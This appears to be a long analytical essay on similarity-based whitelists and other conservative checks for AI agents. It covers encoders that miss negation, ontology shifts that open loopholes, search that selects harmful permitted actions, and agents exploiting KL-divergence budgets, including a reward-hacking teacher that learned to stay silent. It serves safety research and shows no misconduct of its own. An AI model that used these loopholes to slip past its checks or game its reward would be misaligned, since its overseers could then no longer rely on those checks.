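In this example, the whitelist works because one of the numbers measures value. If the encoder recorded only size, deleting the record would exactly match deleting the approved log. Turner tested only the version with named classes. He thought it reasonable to expect that nearby vectors would stand for similar objects, but said this needed more investigation. He doubted that even a learned representation would register a magnet wiping data from a hard drive.

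### Agreement with human judgements

Trained image encoders agree with people to some extent about how similar categories are. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compared encoders' distances between categories with people's. On two large collections of images, the rank correlation was between 0.39 and 0.70 for all but one of the trained encoders, compared with 0.11 for an untrained network. Even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in people's rankings unexplained.

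Encoders do much worse when the important difference is how things are arranged. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested 17 encoders on sets of four views of a scene, one of which contradicted the other three. Each encoder's pick was the view it rated least similar to the rest. The encoders picked the contradictory view about 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. When two objects had swapped places, encoders in the CLIP family succeeded in 10% of cases or fewer.

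People's judgements of similarity depend on what they are asked to compare, as Goodman argued about the bags at the airport. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgements of how similar images were in specified aspects, such as colour, pose or lighting, and found that the answers changed with the aspect. The results from even the strongest general-purpose models often differed from people's judgements. A model they trained on these judgements matched people more closely, and its users can specify the aspect in a text prompt. Designers could use a similar model to check whether two actions are alike in preserving irreplaceable data, but only if they had already thought of that aspect.

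Text encoders often handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share a topic and nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that were identical except that one said funding "may" be available and the other said it "may very well" be. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes such errors to encoders learning what words mean from the words around them, since a statement and its negation appear in similar contexts.

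The same weakness affects software that agents already use. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a component that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarms for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from anyone reporting chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, yet the similarity was 0.96. The component did even worse when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed.

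A stricter threshold would not have solved this, because the scores overlapped: the harmful rewrites scored from 0.83 to nearly 1, and 15 faithful ones scored from 0.87 to 0.99. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, but restating it faithfully can replace almost every word. In Frias's texts, simple reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. Similarly, B looks more like the approved command than C does.

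Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original. In this fairer test, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase a higher score than the reversal 79–90% of the time, but the encoder in the audited component did no better than chance. Some encoders therefore represent the difference between a reversal and a paraphrase. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that compare images with text. Adding "not" moves the text vector in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflects this shift poorly.

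Turning that information into a reliable rule is harder. When Frias put one of the best encoders into the audited component, the component still performed no better than chance on separately written texts. Accounting for shared words raised accuracy to 75% on Frias's original texts, but only to 53% on the separately written ones. The study covered one deployed component and small sets of short instructions, all written by one language model, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Even so, a whitelist that relies on an ordinary text encoder could easily permit the reverse of an approved instruction.

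### Evidence from agents' actions

The same agent action may be safe in one context and unsafe in another. Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Agent Safety From Within*, using pairs of recorded agent runs in which every message and the final action were identical. Only the description of the tool the agent called differed, and in one run of each pair it made the call unsafe, so comparing the raw actions would not distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one.

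Jiao and Anderson gave these pairs to three guard models, which are language models that label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' scores ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance. But the researchers found a direction in the guards' internal vectors along which the unsafe run ranked higher in up to 94% of pairs, and in up to 98% for general-purpose models. The same edit to a tool the agent never called had almost no effect. The direction for unsafe tool use was also nearly at right angles to the one for openly harmful content, so an encoder that separates harmful messages from harmless ones may not separate unsafe tool calls from safe ones.

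These results suggest that a model can represent an important difference that has little effect on the ordinary distance between vectors, because straight-line distance weights every direction equally. Training a classifier can correct this weighting. Jiao and Anderson trained one on the internal vectors, and it scored 86.2 out of 100 on average across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. When they left each benchmark out of training and then tested on it, the scores were 65.7 and 61.1, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore depended on having seen similar cases during training.

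Learned distances have worked better for recognising successful copies. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce human improvements that made a training program faster. Agents whose code the encoder placed closer to the human solution had usually achieved more of the speed-up, especially when they had received detailed hints. But these agents were trying to copy a known solution, so similar code usually meant similar results. The test didn't include programs that resembled the human solution but did something harmful.

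### What an encoder leaves out

The best argument for learned features is that they can capture things nobody has written down. A person who pairs two robot movements doesn't need to know which features led to the choice. The SIRL experiments show that an encoder can recover some of those features from such choices. Learned features can also ignore differences in wording that would make a text comparison reject C. An encoder trained on varied examples might detect a kind of harm that designers missed when listing outcomes by hand.

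However, nobody can tell what an encoder ignores by looking at its vectors, because the numbers in them have no labels. By contrast, a person can read the pattern for build logs and see that it requires a particular folder. Bobu and colleagues could measure what SIRL's vectors had missed only because they already knew the true features, and a whitelist's designers usually don't know them.

Designers can still test for omissions they suspect by using pairs of cases that look alike but deserve different decisions. Such tests are easy to neglect. Frias examined the test suites of four software components that rely on text similarity, and none included two texts with similar wording and opposite meanings. The disk-cleaning agent's designers can check that their encoder separates A from B, because they know about the audit record. But they have no reason to write a test for another folder that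 holds the only copy of something they have never heard of.

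## When the system's concepts change

An encoder may change after it has passed its tests. Developers replace models with newer versions, and an agent that keeps learning may come to represent the same server differently. An ontology shift is any such change in the concepts or features a system uses to represent the world. The accepted set depends on both the representation f and the stored examples, so a change in f can let in new actions even if nobody edits the whitelist.

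### Re-encoding, splits and mergers

Ontology shifts take three basic forms, and a real update usually mixes them.

- A **re-encoding** keeps every distinction but writes it differently. The stored vectors go out of date, although designers who kept the original cases can encode them again.
- A **split** divides one concept into several. For example, an agent that knew only "files" may start to distinguish files with a backup from sole copies. If the whitelist describes an approved example only as "a file", nobody can tell from it which sort people approved.
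- A **merger** treats several concepts as one. An approved case and a harmful one can end up with the same description, and the approval then covers both.

Suppose an encoder describes each case with two numbers. It places an approved case at (1, 0) and a harmful one at (0, −1). They are about 1.41 apart, so a rule that allows only cases within 0.5 of an approved one blocks the harmful case. A new encoder then rotates every vector by 90 degrees, which moves the approved case to (0, 1) and the harmful one to (1, 0). The whitelist still holds the old vector (1, 0), so the harmful case matches it exactly and the rule allows it. The approved case is 1.41 away from its stored vector, so the rule blocks it.

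If the designers kept the original record of the approved case, they can run it through the new encoder and store (0, 1) instead. The harmful case is then 1.41 away again. The old threshold still works because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, but other re-encodings may require a new threshold. If the new encoder also halved every vector, a harmful case that used to be 0.8 away from the approved one would be only 0.4 away, and it would pass unless the designers halved the threshold too.

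If a new encoder maps an approved case and a harmful one to the same point, re-encoding the original records with it won't separate them. Suppose the approved case was at (0, 1) and the harmful one at (0, −1), where the second number recorded whether another copy of the file exists. If the new encoder drops that number, both records encode to 0, and no threshold can separate them.

A split is the reverse change, in which an encoder that records one number is replaced by one that records both. If the designers kept the original case, the new encoder places it at (0, 1), and the rule now blocks the harmful case it used to permit. If they kept only the old description, 0, they have to guess where to place the example.

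*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal version of this test. Its "linear ontology translation" is a linear function that recovers the old features of every case from the new ones. This function turns each vector back by 90 degrees for the rotation and discards the added number for the split. No such function exists for the merger, because it would have to map 0 to both (0, 1) and (0, −1).

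### The floor and the tiles

Turner described a case of this kind for his own whitelist, which penalises any change in an object's class that isn't on the list. If the list doesn't permit a floor to become tiles, an agent that breaks up a tiled floor receives a penalty. But the agent could come to see the floor as many tiles. Each tile is still a tile after the agent pulls it up, so removing tiles would no longer count as a side effect.

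Suppose the agent is 95% sure before the work that it is looking at a floor, and 5% sure afterwards. The penalty is proportional to the 90 percentage points of belief that moved from "floor" to "tiles". Under the new concepts, the agent is 95% sure that each object is a tile both before and after the work, so the penalty is zero.

The new description adds detail by counting the tiles separately, but it doesn't distinguish an intact floor from a heap of tiles, because none of its classes depends on how the tiles are joined. More detailed concepts are therefore not always safer. A similar loophole could appear on the server if the agent began to describe the disk as blocks of storage instead of files, because an ordinary deletion leaves every block in place.

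Nobody edited the whitelist in either example, and the agent may have adopted the new concepts because they gave better predictions, not because it was looking for a loophole. A whitelist is supposed to block anything its designers didn't consider, but it can block only the changes that the system detects.

Turner listed a stable ontology, meaning that the system's concepts don't change, among the assumptions of his method. He was at first optimistic about relaxing this assumption, because it seemed clear to him that the rules before and after a change should give the same worlds the same scores. That is a goal, not a way to reach it. He thought it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist still works after the concepts change, even knowing how the old concepts corresponded to the new ones.

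### Translating between world models

Most of the theory concerns agents with goals, but it also applies to whitelists if approved states have a utility of 1 and all others 0. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its model may contain no atoms, so the goal would no longer refer to anything. Programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the model. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world outside the sensors, and an agent may tamper with a signal that only represents that world.

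His method instead translates each state *s* of the new model into a probability distribution φ over the states *o* of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) U_old(*o*).

To find φ, a program searches for it together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. The program translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. This should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. The program measures each mismatch with the KL divergence and adjusts both maps to reduce the total.

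De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then corrected to a corridor with five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and divided the new middle location almost equally between the two old interior locations. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

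The result is less clear when the approved location is in the interior. If people had approved only the second location from the left, the same map would give the new middle location an approval of about 0.5. This number comes from how the program matched the two models and isn't evidence that standing there is half safe. Under a cautious rule, the system would refuse the middle location or ask somebody.

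De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large models. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. If an approved state on a whitelist turns out to be two states, one of them harmful, both may translate back to the approved state and inherit its approval, because the translation can't add a distinction that the old concepts lacked.

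### Finding old concepts in a new model

Yudkowsky examines a harder version of the problem, in which nobody knows in advance how the new model will represent things. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an agent with unlimited computing power has to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers don't know about nuclear physics, so they let it consider only universes made of indivisible atoms.

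Yudkowsky expected that when experiments revealed nuclei, the diamond-making agent would conclude that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms was simulating nuclear physics, and would try to make diamond outside the simulation. A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, but he knew of no formula that would produce this response. He also expected practical systems to run into this problem long before they discovered new physics, as soon as they found a more efficient way to represent diamond.

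Even a good formula would leave some cases open. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of a human mind. More facts about brains don't settle the question, because splitting a concept can require a new value judgement, which on a whitelist means a new approval.

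He suggests several lines of research. Developers could restrict an agent to models that people can search, then look in its model for whatever fits a description of diamond or whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. The agent could also ask its programmers about ambiguous cases, and they might have to inspect its model again each time the model changes. However, the agent must still be able to recognise its programmers in the new model to consult them.

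In a comment on the entry, Christiano objected that the difficulty seemed to come from writing the goal directly in the agent's own concepts, which he considered an obvious dead end. He argued that if an agent had learned from experience what a programmer is, it could use the same process to relearn this under a new theory of physics. Re-encoding the original approved cases follows the same logic. It works if the process draws the boundary in the same place the second time, which Christiano assumes but doesn't establish.

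A companion entry, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, proposes a default for such translations. If something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should value its components in the same way. Someone who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This principle concerns how people ought to respond and doesn't provide an algorithm. It is unclear how to apply it when the old concept lumped different things together, as with someone who valued the "heat" of both chilli peppers and fireplaces.

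The default is safer for protections than for permissions. If a protected floor turns out to consist of tiles, then at worst, protecting every tile causes some needless refusals. But if people have approved deleting "logs", and these turn out to include disposable logs and audit records, extending the approval to both would permit candidate B.

The entry also gives the example of people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that this fluid was what they valued. After learning their mistake, they could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, or return to their original feeling for warmth. The second option usually makes more sense. Similarly, designers can return to the cases people approved instead of searching for the nearest new equivalent of an old vector.

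### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed model splintering as a way to notice that an old concept has become ambiguous. He describes a model by its features, the environments where it applies, and the probabilities that connect the features. A refined model covers at least the same environments and is better in some way, such as being more accurate. There are usually several ways to extend a reward from the old features to the new ones without changing the scores of familiar cases. The reward splinters if the natural extensions disagree about other cases in the refined model.

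In one of his examples, every object is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg, and an AI gets a reward for each red object. Once the AI's model includes texture, a reward for each smooth object would give the same total. The two rewards would differ if a furry red cube appeared. On the server, every approved deletion so far may have removed a file that was in `/tmp` and could be generated again. "Delete files in `/tmp`" and "delete files that can be generated again" would then fit the approvals equally well, but only the first rule would allow the AI to delete the only copy of someone's results if it were saved in `/tmp`.

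Armstrong suggests that the AI become more conservative or ask people at that point. He also advises comparing each new model with the original training situation rather than with the latest extension. Suppose the agent settles on "files in `/tmp`" before it learns which files can be generated again. Its current rule then looks unambiguous, although the original approvals also fit "files that can be generated again".

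The method assumes that the refined model contains the feature on which the extensions disagree. It therefore works better for splits than for mergers, because mergers remove the features that would reveal a disagreement. Armstrong also doesn't specify what makes an extension natural or how large a disagreement has to be, so designers would need to decide both for each system.

### Whether learned features survive an update

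Old vectors are often useless with an unrelated encoder. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, encoded the same texts with five models. For most pairs of models, the two vectors for a text had a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers ranked 8,192 candidates by similarity, the correct match came at about position 4,100 on average, as it would by chance. The exceptions were pairs among the three models built on the same earlier network, BERT, which had similarities of 0.38 to 0.68.

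The models nevertheless arranged ordinary texts in related ways. Jha and colleagues trained a network to translate between two models' vectors without showing it which vectors came from the same text. Translation raised the similarities to between 0.74 and 0.92 and ranked the correct match first for 82–100% of texts. Results on medical records were much less consistent. One translation had an average similarity of 0.82 but ranked the correct record first only 1% of the time. A whitelist that relied on such a translation could keep the general subject of an approved case but lose the details that made it acceptable.

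Engineers who run large search systems also must choose between translating vectors and re-encoding everything. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) translated new queries so they could search old vectors. In tests on text, this recovered 95–99% of the results the new model would have found with a fully re-encoded collection. When the old model was a much simpler kind, the figure fell to about 72%.

In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) objected that a translation is worthwhile only if it beats the old model. In one upgrade, the share of relevant documents in the top ten results was 0.83 with the old model, 0.88 with the new one, and 0.41 with a learned rotation between them. Across the main set of upgrades, rotations kept between 6% and 98% of the new model's performance, with a median of 60%. The researchers tried five kinds of translation on 15 pairs of models and beat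 the old model on only one pair, by less than 0.005. These experiments measured search rather than approval, but they suggest that designers should encode the original examples again with the new model if they can.

A particular distinction can survive even if a model's internal vectors as a whole have moved. Researchers test this with probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from those vectors. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four models. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

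The probes still worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured them by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used in training, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. Larger rotations weren't associated with larger drops in AUC.

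AUC measures only how well the probes rank cases, but a whitelist also depends on its threshold. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming requests in the original models and 38–68% in the reasoning models. An update can therefore preserve the order of cases and still change which ones the whitelist permits.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage in 2,520 tests on two models. The table shows how often AUC fell by at least 0.05.

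| Update or property | Tests with a fall of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the model's weights with fewer bits) | 2% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of added weights) | 43% |
| QLoRA (the same on a quantised model) | 54% |
| Private information, all updates | 57% |
| Requests a model should refuse, all updates | 8% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that use similar alarming words. Duan's most stable probes, those in the last row, also used XSTest. The small losses Tsatsos found may therefore be partly due to the property being tested, and they are little evidence that losses would be small for properties such as privacy.

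Most of the damage in Duan's tests looked like concepts being re-encoded rather than merged. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of what had been lost. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the new internal vectors with the old ones repaired all 111 failures that needed it, without any new labels.

An encoder that takes its vector from the end of a prompt may also need more checking after an update than one that takes it from the text being assessed. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. Probes could distinguish human-written from AI-written text, but the models' own answers were unreliable, and post-training made them worse on average. In two models, Laubrock swapped internal vectors between versions saved at different stages of training. From the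 middle layers on, swapping the vectors at positions after the text transferred the change in the answers, but swapping those within the text did not.

Like other tests of encoders, these experiments could reveal the loss only of distinctions that researchers had thought to label.

### Updating the whitelist safely

Designers can avoid the problem for a while by giving the whitelist its own frozen encoder, so that the distance between any two fixed inputs stays the same when the agent's model changes. Text patterns are also stable, since retraining the agent doesn't affect which commands they match. But a frozen encoder can't learn a distinction that turns out to matter, and it may represent new tools badly.

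The designers also have to freeze the entire encoder, because a fixed probe on a changing network can fail in the way Duan measured. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when developers train a model to lower a fixed probe's score, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

Encoding the approved examples again takes little computing time, because a whitelist is far smaller than a search engine's collection. On the hardware that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used, encoding 50 passages took at most 187 milliseconds, so 5,000 examples of that length would take under 20 seconds. The designers need the original records, including any facts about the server that people relied on when they approved the examples. They should also keep cases that people refused, to check the threshold after each update.

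A stricter rule requires acceptance under both the old and the new concepts:

permit *a* if d_old(*a*) ≤ t_old and d_new(*a*) ≤ t_new,

where each d is the distance from *a* to the nearest approved example under that encoder. If the old examples and threshold stay in place, the update can't add anything to the accepted set. The table applies three remedies to the harmful cases from the two-number examples, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

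| Shift | Frozen old encoder | New encoder, examples encoded again | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Merger | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |
| Split | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |

Requiring both would also catch the broken floor, because it still counts as a change under the old concepts. It can't catch harm that neither encoder represents, and needless refusals accumulate with each update. If each of ten updates independently refused 3% of harmless cases, together they would block about 26% of them. The old encoder must also keep running, even after its concepts describe the agent's work poorly.

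Designers can limit these problems by running the old and new rules on a log of past actions and having people review every action whose status changed. If 0.4% of 20,000 actions changed status, people would have 80 to review. Reviewers may need to restore approval for newly refused actions, and newly permitted ones should stay blocked until somebody approves them. The log can't include harmful actions that no agent has yet proposed, so the designers should also keep running the old rule on new actions and send any disagreement to a person.

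The reviewers should see both descriptions of each action. Someone who reads only "move 400 tiles" may approve a job they would refuse if it were described as "tear up the kitchen floor".

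## How optimisation finds harmful cases that count as similar

A whitelist can also fail even if its concepts don't change. An agent looks for the permitted action that scores best on its task, so if even a few permitted actions are both harmful and high-scoring, it will tend to choose those. Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy is then the best-scoring action that wrongly counts as similar to an approved example.

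### Choosing the best permitted action

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 accepted cases is harmful, and that every harmful case scores higher than every harmless one. A system that picks one accepted case at random picks a harmful one 0.01% of the time. A system that samples N accepted cases at random and chooses the highest-scoring one will choose a harmful case whenever the sample contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ᴺ.

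| Permitted cases examined | Chance that the best one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An auditor who checked 1,000 permitted cases at random would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time. The rule could therefore pass an audit and still fail almost every time a capable agent used it. To keep the risk below 1% for an agent that examines 100,000 cases, the designers would need a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 10 million. A successor that searches harder may need a stricter rule.

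These figures depend on how harm relates to the score. If the two are unrelated, the highest-scoring of 100,000 cases is harmful only 0.01% of the time. But even if only one harmful case in ten outscores all the harmless ones, that rises to at least 63%. On the server, an agent scored on how much disk space it frees has reason to prefer large files, and archives and backups are often much larger than disposable logs.

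*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of selection in a simulated robot. At each decision, the robot's model proposed up to 75 short movements. A checking program simulated each one to predict whether it would break a safety rule and how far it would advance the task. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the program, such as misplacing objects by about 10 cm in each direction.

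One analysis discarded every movement that the program predicted to be unsafe and took the highest-scoring one that remained, which amounts to a whitelist followed by a search. This procedure chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. The first count leaves out 268 decisions in which none of the five candidates looked safe, which may explain part of the rise.

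Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, the share of runs with a violation fell slightly as the robot searched more candidates, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate checking program it fell to 4.5%, so the errors cancelled most of the benefit. In a few tasks, the errors caused violations to increase with more search. When the robot had to put down a banana, violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although this task had only ten runs per setting and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Seventy-five candidates is also a small search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection distorts a model's answers without improving their true quality.

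### Suspiciously special cases

Yudkowsky saw this problem in his own proposal. In Arbital's entry on conservative concepts, he conceded that if designers rely on conservatism to restrain a powerful search, conservatism becomes a "mission-critical component" that must itself have "no loopholes". He thought the idea might be simple enough to have none, but he couldn't rule them out.

He had hoped that a conservative system would stay near the centre of what people had approved. The acceptance rule doesn't ensure this, because it treats a case just inside the threshold the same as an exact match. If scores rise with distance from the approved examples, the agent will choose cases just inside the threshold.

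As a remedy, he suggests a further test for suspiciously special cases. The system would treat a case as exceptional, and so not conservative, if it was the only one within the concept with some other special property the search was looking for. For example, if one permitted clean-up plan frees 900 GB and no other frees more than 5 GB, the system would stop and refer the plan to a person.

Yudkowsky noted that such a test could run into problems of self-reference, since every plan is special at least in having been planned by the AI. Harmful cases may also not be unique, since 100,000 permitted cases in the worked example would include about ten of them. Designers could instead flag any small group of unusually good cases, but this would also flag lucky finds, such as a forgotten 900 GB log. That may be acceptable for a task where people have time to look at the best few plans.

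### Searching over measures

Optimisation can also search over similarity measures rather than cases. Designers seldom keep the first measure they think of, and may try many combinations of encoder, distance and threshold. Suppose each of 100 candidate measures independently has a 2% chance of classing a particular harmful plan as similar to an approved example. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so anyone who wanted the plan approved and could choose the measure would probably succeed.

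If the designers choose the measure independently of the plan, the risk stays at 2%. Real measures also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share training data. In the extreme case where all 100 always agree, trying more than one doesn't change the result.

However, a team can favour the harmful plan without knowing that it exists. Because users complain mainly about needless refusals, the team seldom hears about false acceptances. Suppose ten of the 100 measures are lenient and accept the plan with probability 11%, while the other 90 accept it with probability 1%. The average is still 2%. If the team keeps whichever measure refuses the fewest harmless actions in its log, it will probably choose a lenient one, which raises the risk of accepting the plan to 11%. The team can't see this difference in its log unless the log contains harmful cases of the same sort. It also can't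 reuse the harmful cases it tuned on as a fair test, because it has already chosen a measure that handles them.

Something similar happened when Khattar and colleagues tried to repair their robot's choices. They tuned the weights on predicted safety and predicted progress so that the chosen movements would do well on an accurate score, which counted safety and progress equally. When the checking program misplaced objects, the tuning set the weight on predicted safety to zero, so the safety prediction no longer affected the robot's choices, even though the target score included safety. Runs with a violation rose from 51 to 55 out of 600, which is too small a change to mean much.

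### Staying close to an imitator

A language model's reference policy is often a network trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies whether an agent that stays close to such a network also stays close to how those people behave.

With an ordinary distance it would. If a proposed policy π is close to the imitator β, and β is close to the trusted people's policy τ, then π can't be far from τ. This property is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't have it. Suppose the trusted people never run a certain command, while the imitator and the new policy each run it with probability 0.001. Then:

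- D(π ‖ β) = 0, because the new policy matches the imitator.
- D(τ ‖ β) = ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats, so the imitator looks excellent.
- D(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what the people never do.

Training an imitator minimises only D(τ ‖ β). The imitator has to give high probability to what people do, but it is penalised very little for leaving some probability on actions they would never take. An agent can then search for whichever of those actions scores best.

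Their Theorem 1 shows how little divergence this can take. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could predict the trusted people's actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and the weights change as the imitator sees more of what people do. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any score v below the best achievable one, there is a policy whose expected score is above v and whose total divergence from the imitator, from then on, is less than

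K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for some extra code. The proof builds the policy as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a policy that scores above v.
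2. The variant needs some number Δ of extra bits to describe U, E and the target score. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no earlier observation can favour the original.
4. When E happens, variants of this kind hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. An agent that follows the high-scoring policy from then on diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits.

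If Δ were 30 bits, for example, a budget of about 21 nats would be enough for the switch, however long the agent ran afterwards. Over 10,000 actions, that averages 0.002 nats per action. The result is worrying when near-maximal scores are dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get them is to seize control of the reward signal. The trusted people might never do that, but an open-minded imitator still assigns some probability to their doing it in a situation it has never seen.

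More training data hardly helps. The bound doesn't depend directly on how much the imitator has seen, though simple events gradually stop being new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time alone keeps producing simple new events, because a round-numbered step such as 1,000,000 takes few bits to describe. An agent could copy the imitator faithfully until that step and still have its whole budget left.

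The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and Δ is unknown for real networks. The proof shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. A budget well below Δ might still prevent the switch. The problem also comes from using an imitation, not from KL divergence alone, because an agent with a finite divergence from the trusted policy itself could never take an action that the trusted policy would never take.

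### The teacher who said nothing

The researchers then tested part of the argument on a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. Another program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward.

With a fixed penalty on divergence, the agent either ignored the penalty or failed to learn anything, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a set divergence budget per conversation. The budget was either 10 or 20 nats for 256 tokens.

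When allowed to diverge from the reference model by up to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, the reference model itself predicted more of them, so further silence added little divergence. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more empty replies and therefore more reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't stay completely silent, but it used nearly all of the allowed divergence to move towards silence.

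GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original model the better teacher in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7% with the 20-nat agent. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token. Even so, empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

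A budget of b nats can make an event certain if the reference policy gives it probability e^(−b). For 10 nats, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the imitator learned from.

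This is modest evidence. The researchers made seven training runs with one language model, discarded one run because the agent had learned too little, and relied on a judge that is weak by current standards. An unhelpful teacher is also very different from an agent that escapes human control. The experiment does show an agent using a small budget to adopt and keep a simple pattern to which its reference model gave a low but nonzero probability. As a remedy, the researchers propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

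Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance makes things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could spend 1% of its runs doing something that the trusted policy never does, which a limit on KL divergence would forbid. Moving 1% of the probability adds the same distance whichever actions receive it, so the agent does best by moving it to the actions with the highest expected score. Cohen and colleagues prove that these are the only actions that become more likely, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. An occupancy penalty would not fix a poor reference either, because the agent would still be staying close to the imitator.

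### How far learned distances can be fooled

Learned distances between individual cases also become unreliable when someone searches for their mistakes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* measures how often encoders agree with people about which of two images is more like a third. Ordinary encoders agreed 82–90% of the time. After attackers made tiny changes to the third image, agreement fell to about 1% or less. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the changes reversed nearly every answer that had agreed with people.

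Five encoders trained to resist such changes still agreed with people 52–80% of the time. On a second, harder set of images, agreement fell to between 5% and 24% for four of them. The paper also tests a system much like a whitelist, which recognises sexual or otherwise unsuitable images by comparing them with stored examples. Ordinary encoders were right on more than 90% of unaltered images, but once attackers had disguised the unsafe ones as safe, they were right on fewer than 40%, compared with 75% for the robust encoder.

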